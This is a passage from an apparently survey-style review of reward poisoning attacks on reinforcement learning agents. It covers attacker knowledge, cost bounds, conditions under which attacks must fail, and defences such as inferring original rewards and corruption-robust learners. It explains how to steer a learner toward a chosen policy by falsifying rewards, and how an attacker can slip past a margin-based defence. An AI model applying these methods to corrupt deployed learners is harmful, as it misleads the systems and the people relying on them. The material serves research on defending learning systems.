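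U2 uses the first learners to explore. It gives them random rewards that don't depend on their actions, and the proof shows that a competent learner must then try every action in every state many times. If it neglected one action, it could not distinguish its environment from similar ones where that action was slightly better or slightly worse. It would choose badly in one of them, which contradicts the assumption that it learns well in every environment. This result is also of interest outside security, because it means any no-regret learner can be used to explore an environment before anyone has chosen a task.

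Once the attacker has enough data, it works out which environments are consistent with them. It then makes an off-target modification large enough to work in all of these environments and applies it to the remaining learners. With $L$ learners that take $T$ steps each, the average cost is, with high probability, at most about

$$\frac{k_0}{L}\,C+\big(\Delta^*+m+\lambda\big)\,\frac{\text{SubOpt}(T)}{T}.$$

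The first term is the cost of exploring with $k_0$ learners at up to $C$ per step, and the second is the cost of the attack itself. $\text{SubOpt}(T)$ bounds the number of mistakes a learner makes in $T$ steps, and $\lambda$ is a penalty for each departure from the target. $\Delta^*$ is the largest change a fully informed attacker would need, and $m$ is the extra change the attacker accepts because of its uncertainty. Since $k_0$ grows only as the logarithm of $L$, both terms go to zero as $L$ and $T$ increase.

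The attacker's ignorance therefore does not protect learners in the long run, but the attacker may need a very long time to learn enough. One example is an environment with two states and two actions, rewards between 0 and 1, noise with standard deviation 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a million learners. To be 99% sure of its estimates and keep $m$ to 1, the attacker must see each action in each state at least 24 million times before it can stop exploring under U2's rule. If each learner takes 100,000 steps, spread evenly over the states and actions, this uses up about 1,000 learners. That is a small share of a million simulated agents, but a seller could hardly wait so long. With a discount factor of 0.99, the attacker needs roughly 10,000 times as many observations.

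The proof also requires that there are finitely many states, that every policy visits all of them, and that learners reliably find nearly optimal policies. The main paper reports no experiments, so it does not show how much faster the attack might work in practice.

### Deep reinforcement learning

Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks in place of tables, and none of the guarantees above cover it. The early evidence comes from experiments on small simulated tasks. In *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, Sun, Huo and Huang (2020) attacked four policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust a network's action probabilities directly. The attacker predicts how altered data would change the learner's next update, and saves its limited budget for the updates it can influence most.

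In two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, the attack led learners to a target policy of always going right. It worked whether it changed rewards, observed states or actions. In other tests, it lowered the learners' total reward more effectively than random changes, some of which helped the learner. The attacker did not know the environment. It did know which algorithm the learner used, even in the version where it could not see the learner's network. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that poisoning remains difficult in practice because of the computation it takes and the uncertainty of the environments.

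Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the learning algorithm. They tested six algorithms on eight standard tasks and allowed the attacker to corrupt between 0.5% and 20% of training steps. In each state, their attacks penalize either one randomly chosen action or every action except a randomly chosen one. As in an off-target modification, the penalties become rare once the learner avoids the penalized actions. These attacks usually lowered performance substantially but failed in some cases, such as one algorithm on the landing task. Changing rewards at random moments had much less effect because it shifts every action's average reward equally.

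Xu and colleagues say they cannot induce a chosen target policy with these attacks. Their result is therefore much weaker than policy teaching requires. There are usually many bad policies, and an attacker who accepts any of them does not have to find rewards that lead the agent to a particular one.

*Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (Li, Zhang and Wu, 2024) returns to attacks that aim for a target policy in a tabular setting. The attacker does not know the transition probabilities, only which states can follow which. It solves a version of Ma and colleagues' optimization problem by gradient steps while the agent trains, and changes both the rewards and the next states that the agent observes. In a small maze, a Q-learning agent learned to take a route through penalized squares, with exactly the Q-value margin of 1 that the attacker had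 set. But the simulation supplied a new observation of every action in every state at each round, so the agent never had to explore. The need to explore is what made non-adaptive attacks slow in the five-state chain. Li and colleagues leave a proof of convergence to future work.

### What recent work adds

The most relevant recent result concerns environments with too many states to list. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues assume that rewards and transitions are linear in a set of features. Changing the reward for one action then changes the rewards for others with similar features, so the off-target problem no longer splits into separate smaller problems and sometimes has no solution. When a solution exists, an attacker who knows the environment can make any no-regret learner follow the target in all but a vanishing share of episodes, at a vanishing average cost.

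They also describe an attacker who estimates the environment during the attack. The attacker first makes the target look best, at some cost, then uses the resulting data to design a lower-cost off-target penalty. Over $T$ episodes, the total cost and the number of departures from the target grow no faster than about $T^{3/4}$, so the bound on each per-episode average falls by a factor of 10 when $T$ grows by a factor of 10,000. Unlike U2, this attack needs only one learner. But the attacker must know the features and a suitable set of states in advance, the learner must use a particular type of optimistic algorithm, and the first stage must succeed.

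Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested attacks using target policies that are easy to recognize: a simulated robot running backwards, a car climbing the wrong hill, and a pendulum held out sideways. In environments where their theory predicted that an attack could succeed with little change to the rewards, the attack achieved the target behaviour in 97% to 100% of cases. These environments were linear approximations that a neural network had learned from the original tasks, so the results provide little evidence about attacks on an ordinary deep learner in the original task.

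Other recent attacks aim to make the learner perform poorly. In *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025) attacked learners that train on a fixed data set by altering rare sequences of behaviour to resemble common ones. This leaves the learner with too little evidence about situations it will face. Altering 1% of the data by 5% reduced performance by 90%. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack that changes the rewards in such a data set so that the best recorded behaviour looks poor and the worst looks good. Other researchers have attacked the human comparisons behind numerical rewards instead of the rewards themselves, as in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*.

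### How realistic are these attackers?

The attackers differ most in what they have to know.

| Work | Knowledge of the environment | Knowledge of the learner | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakhsha and colleagues (2020) | Complete | Only that it learns well | Target policy |
| Zhang and colleagues | Complete | Algorithm and current Q-values | Target actions in chosen states |
| Rakhsha and colleagues (2021) | None at first | Only that it learns well | Target policy |
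| Sun and colleagues | None | Algorithm | Target policy or low reward |
| Xu and colleagues | Possible states and actions | None | Low reward |
| Li and colleagues | Which states can follow which | None | Target policy |
| Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, second attack | Features and a suitable set of states | General type | Target policy |
| Zhou and colleagues | None | Enough to train a similar agent | Low reward |

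The assumption that an attacker knows the environment completely is most plausible when the learner trains on shared data or in someone else's simulator. Whoever supplies a data set can read all of it, and a batch learner knows only what the data contain about the environment. Whoever runs a simulator knows its rules. The assumption is much less plausible for an outsider attacking a system that learns from the public, but authors still make it. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), which studies a learning controller for wireless networks, assumes an attacker who knows both the environment and the learning algorithm.

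It is harder to justify the assumption that an attacker can read the learner's current Q-values. An attacker who can read them may well be able to overwrite them, and would then not need to alter rewards. The assumption suits a teacher better, because someone who trains their own agent can inspect it at any time. Zhang and colleagues point out that their method also applies to teaching, where the aim is to get the agent to the right policy quickly.

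Most of these models of online attacks also let the attacker alter any reward, up to some limit on the size or number of changes. But an attacker on a public platform usually controls only its own accounts. Suppose the learner in the two-state example averages reports from many users, and the attacker writes one report in ten. To lower the average reward for staying by 2, the attacker has to lower its own reports by 20. If reports are clicks, which can only be 0 or 1, the attacker can shift the average by at most 0.1, however well it knows the environment.

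Zhang and colleagues and Li and colleagues both cite the real case of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to make racist remarks shortly after its release in 2016. The case shows that hostile users can corrupt a system that learns from them. But those users did not need to compute a least-cost change or know how the system learned, and many kinds of offensive behaviour would have satisfied them.

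## When must reward poisoning fail, and how can a learner defend itself?

An attacker who can change every reward by any amount can make an ordinary Q-learner adopt any policy. An attack is therefore guaranteed to fail only if the attacker is limited in some way. The simplest limit is on the size of each change.

### Changes that are too small to matter

Zhang and colleagues, whose adaptive attacker can read a Q-learner's estimates, also prove when such an attacker must fail. Let $\Delta$ now be the most the attacker can change any single reward. Whatever the attacker does, the learner's Q-values eventually stay within $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ of the correct ones, the same bound as in Ma and colleagues' argument. The proof requires the learner to keep trying every action in every state and to shrink its step sizes at a suitable rate.

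If the correct Q-values of two actions differ by more than $2\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, no attack can reverse their order for good. With $\bar Q$ for the correct optimal Q-values and $\pi^*$ for the original optimal policy, this gives two safe limits:

$$\Delta_1=\frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,\min_s\Big[\bar Q(s,\pi^*(s))-\max_{a\neq\pi^*(s)}\bar Q(s,a)\Big],\qquad
\Delta_2=\frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,\max_s\Big[\bar Q(s,\pi^*(s))-\bar Q(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s))\Big].$$

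If $\Delta<\Delta_1$, the learner ends up with its original optimal policy. If $\Delta<\Delta_2$, the attacker cannot install the target policy, but may still cause other mistakes. Success is certain above a third limit,

$$\Delta_3=\frac{1+\gamma}{2}\,\max_s\Big[\max_{a\neq\pi^{\dagger}(s)}\bar Q(s,a)-\bar Q(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s))\Big]_+,$$

because the attacker can then use the fixed change behind Ma and colleagues' upper bound.

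In the two-state example, staying is worth 10, moving is worth 9 and $\gamma=0.9$. Both safe limits are 0.05, so an attacker who can change rewards only by less than that must fail. The third limit is 0.95, above which an attacker can succeed. The theorems don't determine whether an attack can succeed between these limits.

For the target policy of always moving, the true threshold is 0.5. If the attacker raises the rewards for moving by 0.51 and lowers those for staying by 0.51, moving earns 0.51 and staying 0.49, so the learner moves. No attack can succeed with less than 0.5. Once the learner always prefers moving, its value for moving can settle at no more than $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, but it must settle at $(1-\Delta)/(1-\gamma)$ or more to remain above the value of staying. Both conditions can hold only if $\Delta\ge0.5$.

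Other policies are much easier to induce. Suppose the attacker wants the learner to go to B and stay there. With a limit of 0.06, the attacker can report 1.06 for staying in B, 0.94 for staying in A and 0.06 for moving out of A. In A, moving is then worth 9.60, while staying once before moving is worth 9.58. The limit of 0.05 is exact for this policy, while the limit of 0.95 is about 19 times too high. Small changes add up here, as in the two-room example.

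These guarantees don't limit how long the learner takes to recover. An attacker who stays below the safe limit may still cause many mistakes before the learner's estimates settle.

### Rewards that must stay within a range

Many rewards, such as clicks and star ratings, have natural limits. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studies attackers who must keep every reported reward between 0 and 1 and who change rewards only for actions the target policy would not choose.

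Their counterexample has two states and lasts two steps. Staying earns 0.25 in the first state and 0.6 in the second, and moving earns 1 in either. The attacker wants the agent to stay in both states. An agent that starts in the first state and stays twice earns 0.5. If it moves and then stays, the attacker can report 0 for the move but cannot change the 0.6 that follows, because staying is the target action. Moving first therefore still appears to earn more, 0.6 against 0.5, so the attack fails however much the attacker knows and however long it continues.

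An attacker who can only replace the agent's actions fails too. When the agent tries to move, the attacker can make it stay, but the agent then earns 0.5, the same as under the target policy, so the target never becomes strictly better.

An attacker who can change both actions and rewards can always succeed if target actions have positive rewards. Whenever the agent chooses a non-target action, the attacker replaces it with the target action and reports a reward of 0. If the learner's regret grows as $\sqrt T$, the total attack cost over $T$ episodes is about $\sqrt T$. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the environment.

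The range of possible rewards also matters more than the attacker's knowledge. Rangi and colleagues show that if rewards have no limits, an attacker who initially knows nothing about the environment can steer a single learner by changing rewards alone, again at a cost of about $\sqrt T$. The attacker estimates only the rewards and uses a larger penalty to make up for not knowing the transitions. A learner can block this attack by rejecting rewards outside the possible range, though the attacker can still induce many policies with rewards inside it.

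### When shared features protect a learner

When rewards are stored in a table, an attacker can change one entry without affecting the others. This is often impossible in the linear MDPs that Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues study. Each state-action pair has a list of $d$ features, $\phi(s,a)$, and the reward at step $h$ is a weighted sum of them, $\phi(s,a)^{\top}\theta_h$.

Suppose an agent chooses in each episode whether to deliver one parcel or two, and the learner correctly assumes that it earns a fixed rate per parcel. The rate is 0.5, so the choices earn 0.5 and 1. An attacker wants the agent to deliver one parcel. If the learner kept a table with a separate estimate for each choice, the attacker could report 0 for two parcels and leave the reward for one parcel unchanged. But this learner fits a single rate to all the reports. After 990 true reports of 0.5 for one parcel and ten false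 reports of 0 for two, its best estimate of the rate is 0.48. It still expects to earn 0.96 from two parcels, so it goes back to delivering two. To prevent this, the attacker would have to keep falsifying the reports for one parcel as well.

The general test is a convex program that looks for new reward weights $\theta_h^{\dagger}$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\varepsilon^*=\max_{\varepsilon,\,\theta^{\dagger}}\quad & \varepsilon\\
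\text{subject to}\quad & Q^{\dagger}_h(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s))\ \ge\ Q^{\dagger}_h(s,a)+\varepsilon && \text{for every } a\neq\pi^{\dagger}(s),\\
& \phi(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s))^{\top}\theta_h^{\dagger}=\phi(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s))^{\top}\theta_h,\\
& \lVert\theta_h^{\dagger}\rVert_2\le\sqrt d.
\end{aligned}$$

The first condition makes the target action best, the second leaves that action's reward unchanged, and the third keeps the new rewards bounded. The first two apply at every step $h$, in every state the target policy visits at that step. $Q^{\dagger}$ denotes the Q-values under the new rewards.

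The gap $\varepsilon^*$ is the largest margin the attacker can create without changing the rewards for the target's own actions. In the parcel example, keeping the reward for one parcel at 0.5 fixes the rate, so $\varepsilon^*=0.5-1=-0.5$. If the agent could also deliver no parcels, and the learner allowed for a fixed fee on top of the rate, the gap would be zero. Delivering one parcel would then lie exactly between the alternatives, so it could tie with them but never be the only best choice.

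Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove that an attack whose average cost approaches zero works against every no-regret learner if and only if $\varepsilon^*$ is positive.

If $\varepsilon^*$ is positive, the attacker can use the program's rewards as an off-target modification with a positive margin, and the learner's regret limits the cost as before.

The other direction needs only one no-regret learner that resists. The proof uses LSVI-UCB, which fits Q-values to features by least squares and adds a bonus to actions it has little data on. Suppose a low-cost attack succeeded against this learner. The learner would see the target's actions in almost every episode, and the few falsified rewards would hardly affect its average for them. Its estimates for the target would approach the true values, and the bonuses for those actions would vanish. Since the learner keeps choosing the target, its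 estimates for all other actions must be no higher. Those estimates would then describe rewards that satisfy the program with a gap of at least zero, which is impossible if $\varepsilon^*$ is negative. The case $\varepsilon^* = 0$ has a much shorter proof, which relies on the definition of a successful attack.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call environments without a positive gap "intrinsically robust". The term is a little misleading, because robustness also depends on the learner using the features. A learner that kept a separate estimate for each number of parcels would be easy to fool in the same environment.

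When rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the test also covers Rangi and colleagues' counterexample, where the gap is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1.

The test concerns one fixed target policy, which has to be optimal at every step and in every state it visits. An environment may resist one target and not another. An attacker who only wants the agent to do badly may also succeed where the test finds no danger. The test extends to lists of permitted actions if all the permitted policies visit the same states. Otherwise the attacker has to test the policies one at a time, and there may be far too many to test.

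### Does the test predict real attacks?

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used the program to classify learned linear approximations of four tasks as vulnerable or robust. The tasks were the three control tasks described above and a frozen-lake grid world. For each task, they collected 100 vulnerable and 100 robust environments and attacked a learner for up to 20,000 episodes. They checked whether the attacker's total cost levelled off relative to a straight line fitted to the start of the run, and whether the learner showed the target behaviour.

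| Task | Vulnerable: cost levelled off | Vulnerable: target behaviour appeared | Robust: cost kept rising | Robust: target behaviour did not appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |
| Running robot | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| Car on a hill | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The target behaviour appeared in 7% to 12% of the environments classified as robust. This is consistent with the theorem, which rules out only low-cost attacks.

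A more serious limitation is that every task produced environments of both kinds. The learned features differ between training runs, and the researchers repeated the training until they had enough environments of each kind. The classification therefore applies only to a particular set of learned features, so a designer cannot use it to determine whether the pendulum task itself is safe.

The features also have to be accurate. In a separate test on artificial linear MDPs, small errors in the features often changed the sign of $\varepsilon^*$, while errors in the transitions never did. Errors in the reward weights mattered mainly when $\varepsilon^*$ was near zero. With noise of standard deviation 0.2 in these weights, the classification stayed correct in at least 98% of clear cases, but in only 60% of cases where $\varepsilon^*$ was between −0.1 and 0.1.

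### Working back from a minimal attack

Even when an attack is possible, the learner may be able to limit the damage. An attacker who can falsify every reward forever can make one environment look exactly like another, so the learner needs an additional assumption. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) assumes that the attacker made the smallest change to the rewards that works.

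Their attacker minimizes the Euclidean norm of the change in rewards and requires the target policy to outscore every other policy by $\varepsilon_{\dagger}$. The learner sees only the altered rewards $\hat R$, not the original rewards $\bar R$. It can still work out the target policy, which is the best one under $\hat R$.

A minimal attack leaves traces. The attacker has no reason to lower a rival policy's score further than necessary, so any rival that the attack had to hold down will score exactly $\varepsilon_{\dagger}$ less than the target. As before, it is enough to check the target's neighbours. Let $\Theta$ be the set of neighbours with exactly this margin, each identified by the state $s$ and the different action $a$. Let $\psi^{\pi}$ list the share of time that a policy $\pi$ spends on each combination of state and action. The possible original rewards are then exactly those of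 the form

$$\bar R=\hat R+\sum_{(s,a)\in\Theta}\alpha_{s,a}\,\big(\psi^{(s,a)}-\psi^{\dagger}\big),\qquad \alpha_{s,a}\ge0,$$

where $\psi^{(s,a)}$ belongs to the neighbour and $\psi^{\dagger}$ to the target. To undo the attack, the learner would have to raise rewards where the neighbours spend more time than the target and lower them where they spend less. It knows these directions but not the amounts $\alpha_{s,a}$.

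The original score of any policy $\pi$ is the sum of its rewards weighted by $\psi^{\pi}$, so

$$\rho^{\pi,\bar R}=\rho^{\pi,\hat R}+\sum_{(s,a)\in\Theta}\alpha_{s,a}\,\big\langle\psi^{(s,a)}-\psi^{\dagger},\,\psi^{\pi}\big\rangle.$$

If one of the inner products is negative, a large enough $\alpha_{s,a}$ makes the policy's original score arbitrarily low. If none is negative, the worst case occurs when every $\alpha_{s,a}$ is zero. The safest policy is therefore the one with the highest observed score among those with no negative inner product. The learner can find it by solving a linear program over $\psi^{\pi}$, then dividing the time spent on each action in a state by the total time in that state.

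In the two-state example with the starting state chosen at random, every policy visits both states. An attacker who wants the agent to always move, with a score margin of 0.095, reports rewards of 0.55 for moving and 0.45 for staying. An undefended learner always moves and scores 0 under the original rewards. The conditions above require the defended learner to stay at least half of the time, and because staying appears worse, it stays exactly half of the time. It scores 0.5 under both the observed and the original rewards. A learner that knew the original rewards would score 1.

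Randomizing in this way protects a learner that doesn't know how far the attacker moved the rewards. Any increase in the reward for moving came with an equal decrease for staying, so the two changes cancel, whatever their size, for a learner that divides its time equally between moving and staying.

### What the defence guarantees

The defended policy scores at least as high under the original rewards as under the altered ones. The learner can therefore use the altered rewards to calculate a lower bound on that policy's original performance, but the target policy has no such bound.

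Banihashem and colleagues also compare the defended policy with the target. Let $L_{\dagger}$ be the score that the agent loses by following the target instead of the original optimal policy, and let $\delta$ be the observed score that it gives up by defending itself. If actions do not affect the next state, the defended agent loses at most

$$\max\Big\{\delta,\ \tfrac12\,(L_{\dagger}+\varepsilon_{\dagger})+\delta-\varepsilon_{\dagger}\Big\}.$$

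When $\delta$ and the margin are small, this is about half of the undefended loss. The factor rises towards 1 as actions have more influence on where the agent goes. If one of the inner products is lower for the defended policy than for the target, no bound of this kind is possible, and the defended policy can do worse than the target by an arbitrarily large amount, depending on the original rewards, although the lower bound on the defended policy's own score still holds.

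On a four-state chain, the original optimal policy scored 0.34 under the true rewards and the attacker's target policy scored −0.42. The defended policy scored 0.03, recovering a little over half of the loss. The defence also outperformed the target policy in a navigation task and a grid world, as long as the learner did not underestimate the attacker's margin.

### Misjudging the attacker's margin

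The learner usually doesn't know $\varepsilon_{\dagger}$ and has to choose an upper limit, $\varepsilon_D$, on the margins it considers suspicious. If there was an attack and the limit is high enough, the learner does as well as if it had known $\varepsilon_{\dagger}$, because it can read the true margin from the smallest gap in the observed scores. If the limit is too low, the learner concludes that nobody has tampered with the rewards and follows the target policy.

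A high limit harms the learner when there was no attack. With the true rewards of the two-state example, always staying scores only 0.05 more than its closest neighbours. A learner with a limit of 0.05 or more would suspect that the rewards had been changed to favour staying, so it would move half of the time and halve its score.

An attacker who knows the limit can also get around it by changing the rewards slightly more. If the learner considers margins up to 0.1, the attacker can choose a margin of 0.11. The change to each reward then rises only from 0.55 to about 0.56, and the defence has no effect. Banihashem and colleagues leave attackers who anticipate the defence to future work. Nika, Singla and Radanovic studied online defences against adaptive attackers in 2023.

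The defence also has trouble with random errors, because it looks for neighbours with exactly the same margin. Noise added after the attack makes it miss some of them and so weakens it, although in the experiments the defended policy still did better than the target policy. Accepting roughly equal margins helps when rewards are noisy, but when there is no noise it can include neighbours that the attack did not affect.

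### Learners that tolerate a limited amount of corruption

Corruption-robust learners guarantee that regret grows gradually with $C$, the total amount of corruption, whatever the attacker's goal. In the table, which omits constants and logarithms, $T$ is the number of rounds or episodes. In a bandit problem, the learner faces the same decision repeatedly.

| Problem | Bound on regret |
|---|---|
| Bandit with $K$ actions | $KC+\sum 1/\text{gap}$, summed over the inferior actions |
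| Linear bandit with $d$ features | $d\sqrt T+dC$ |
| MDP with corrupted rewards and transitions | $\sqrt T+C^2$ |
| MDP with changing rewards and corrupted transitions | $\sqrt T+C$ |

The first and last bounds come from earlier work that *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) summarizes. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) reports the bound for linear bandits, and Rangi and colleagues report the bound with $C^2$ for the BARBAR-RL algorithm.

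To keep a learner away from the best policy in most of $T$ episodes, an attacker has to cause regret proportional to $T$. If regret grows with $C^2$, where $C$ is the total change to the rewards, a total change of about $\sqrt T$ may be enough, or 1,000 for a million episodes. If regret grows with $C$, the total change has to be proportional to $T$, so an attacker whose average change per episode shrinks to zero as $T$ grows will fail.

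The damage from a unit of corruption also depends on which action's reward the attacker changes. A learner that tries an action with probability $p$ often divides its reward by $p$ to keep its estimates correct on average. An attacker who waits for an action with a probability of 1% can therefore shift its estimate 100 times as far as with an action that is always chosen. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* considers an attacker who sees both the action and its true reward before corrupting the reward, and gives a learner whose loss from corruption is close to the lowest possible. The learner has to know $C$ in advance.

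Not knowing $C$ weakens the guarantees a learner can have, at least those that hold with high probability. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (2026) proves this for a seller who learns what price to charge. In its example, the seller can tell two markets apart only by charging high prices, all of which lose money in one of the markets. To do well in that market when there is no attacker, the seller must rarely test high prices. An attacker can therefore hide the difference by falsifying only a few sales, and can plan the attack in advance.

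Large gaps between actions make corruption less harmful. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) considers a learner that sees all the rewards after each episode, including those for actions it did not take. Apart from terms that don't depend on $C$ or the gaps, its regret is at most about

$$U+\sqrt{UC},\qquad U=\frac{H^2|S|^2|A|\log^2T}{g},$$

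where $H$ is the number of steps per episode and $g$ is the smallest gap between actions. Doubling the gap halves $U$, and quadrupling the corruption only doubles the second term.

A dependence of this kind is unavoidable in linear bandits. *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (2026) proves that, if $C$ and $T$ are large enough, no learner can guarantee regret below

$$\tfrac1{16}\min\big\{\sqrt T,\ \sqrt{C/g}\big\}.$$

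With $C=400$ and 40,000 rounds, this is 12.5 for a gap of 0.01 and about 4 for a gap of 0.1. The bound holds even with only two actions.

Certified training gives a guarantee for a particular learned policy. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method for learners that train on a fixed data set. It computes how much poisoning the policy can withstand before its action in a given state might change. It also computes a lower bound on the policy's expected total reward. The method distinguishes attackers who corrupt whole sequences during data collection from those who edit single steps afterwards.

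A certificate that the agent's action in a given state will not change is particularly useful against an attacker with a target policy, since the attack fails if the target requires a different action in that state. But it doesn't show that the certified action is good. The regret bounds limit the loss in performance, though only over the whole course of learning, and the learner usually cannot check how large $C$ was.

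### The price for honest designers

Zhang and colleagues recommend designing rewards with large gaps between good and bad actions. With these gaps, an honest designer also needs larger reward changes to alter the agent's behaviour later.

Suppose staying in the two-state example earned 5 instead of 1. The safe limit would rise from 0.05 to 0.25, and an attacker who wanted the agent to always move would have to change rewards by more than 2.5 instead of 0.5. But a teacher who wanted the agent to move by a margin of 1 would have to change all four rewards by 3 instead of 1. If the teacher could only add bonuses, their discounted total would rise from 20 to 60.

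Multiplying every reward by 5 helps against an attacker who can add at most a fixed amount to each reward, but not against one who submits false clicks or ratings, because those would also count five times as much. Against the second kind of attacker, the gap has to be large compared with the range of possible rewards.

Shared features create a similar conflict. If $\varepsilon^*$ is not positive, neither an attacker nor a teacher can make the agent adopt the target policy at a vanishing average cost. To get the agent in the example to deliver one parcel instead of two, the teacher would have to change the reward for one parcel at every delivery.

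A company that trains its own agent can avoid much of this conflict by controlling who has access to the rewards, because it can still rewrite them itself with little effort. Parents and employers can't rewrite what a child or an employee wants. They have to offer incentives that outweigh existing preferences, so strong preferences that protect someone from bad influences also make that person harder to influence for the better.
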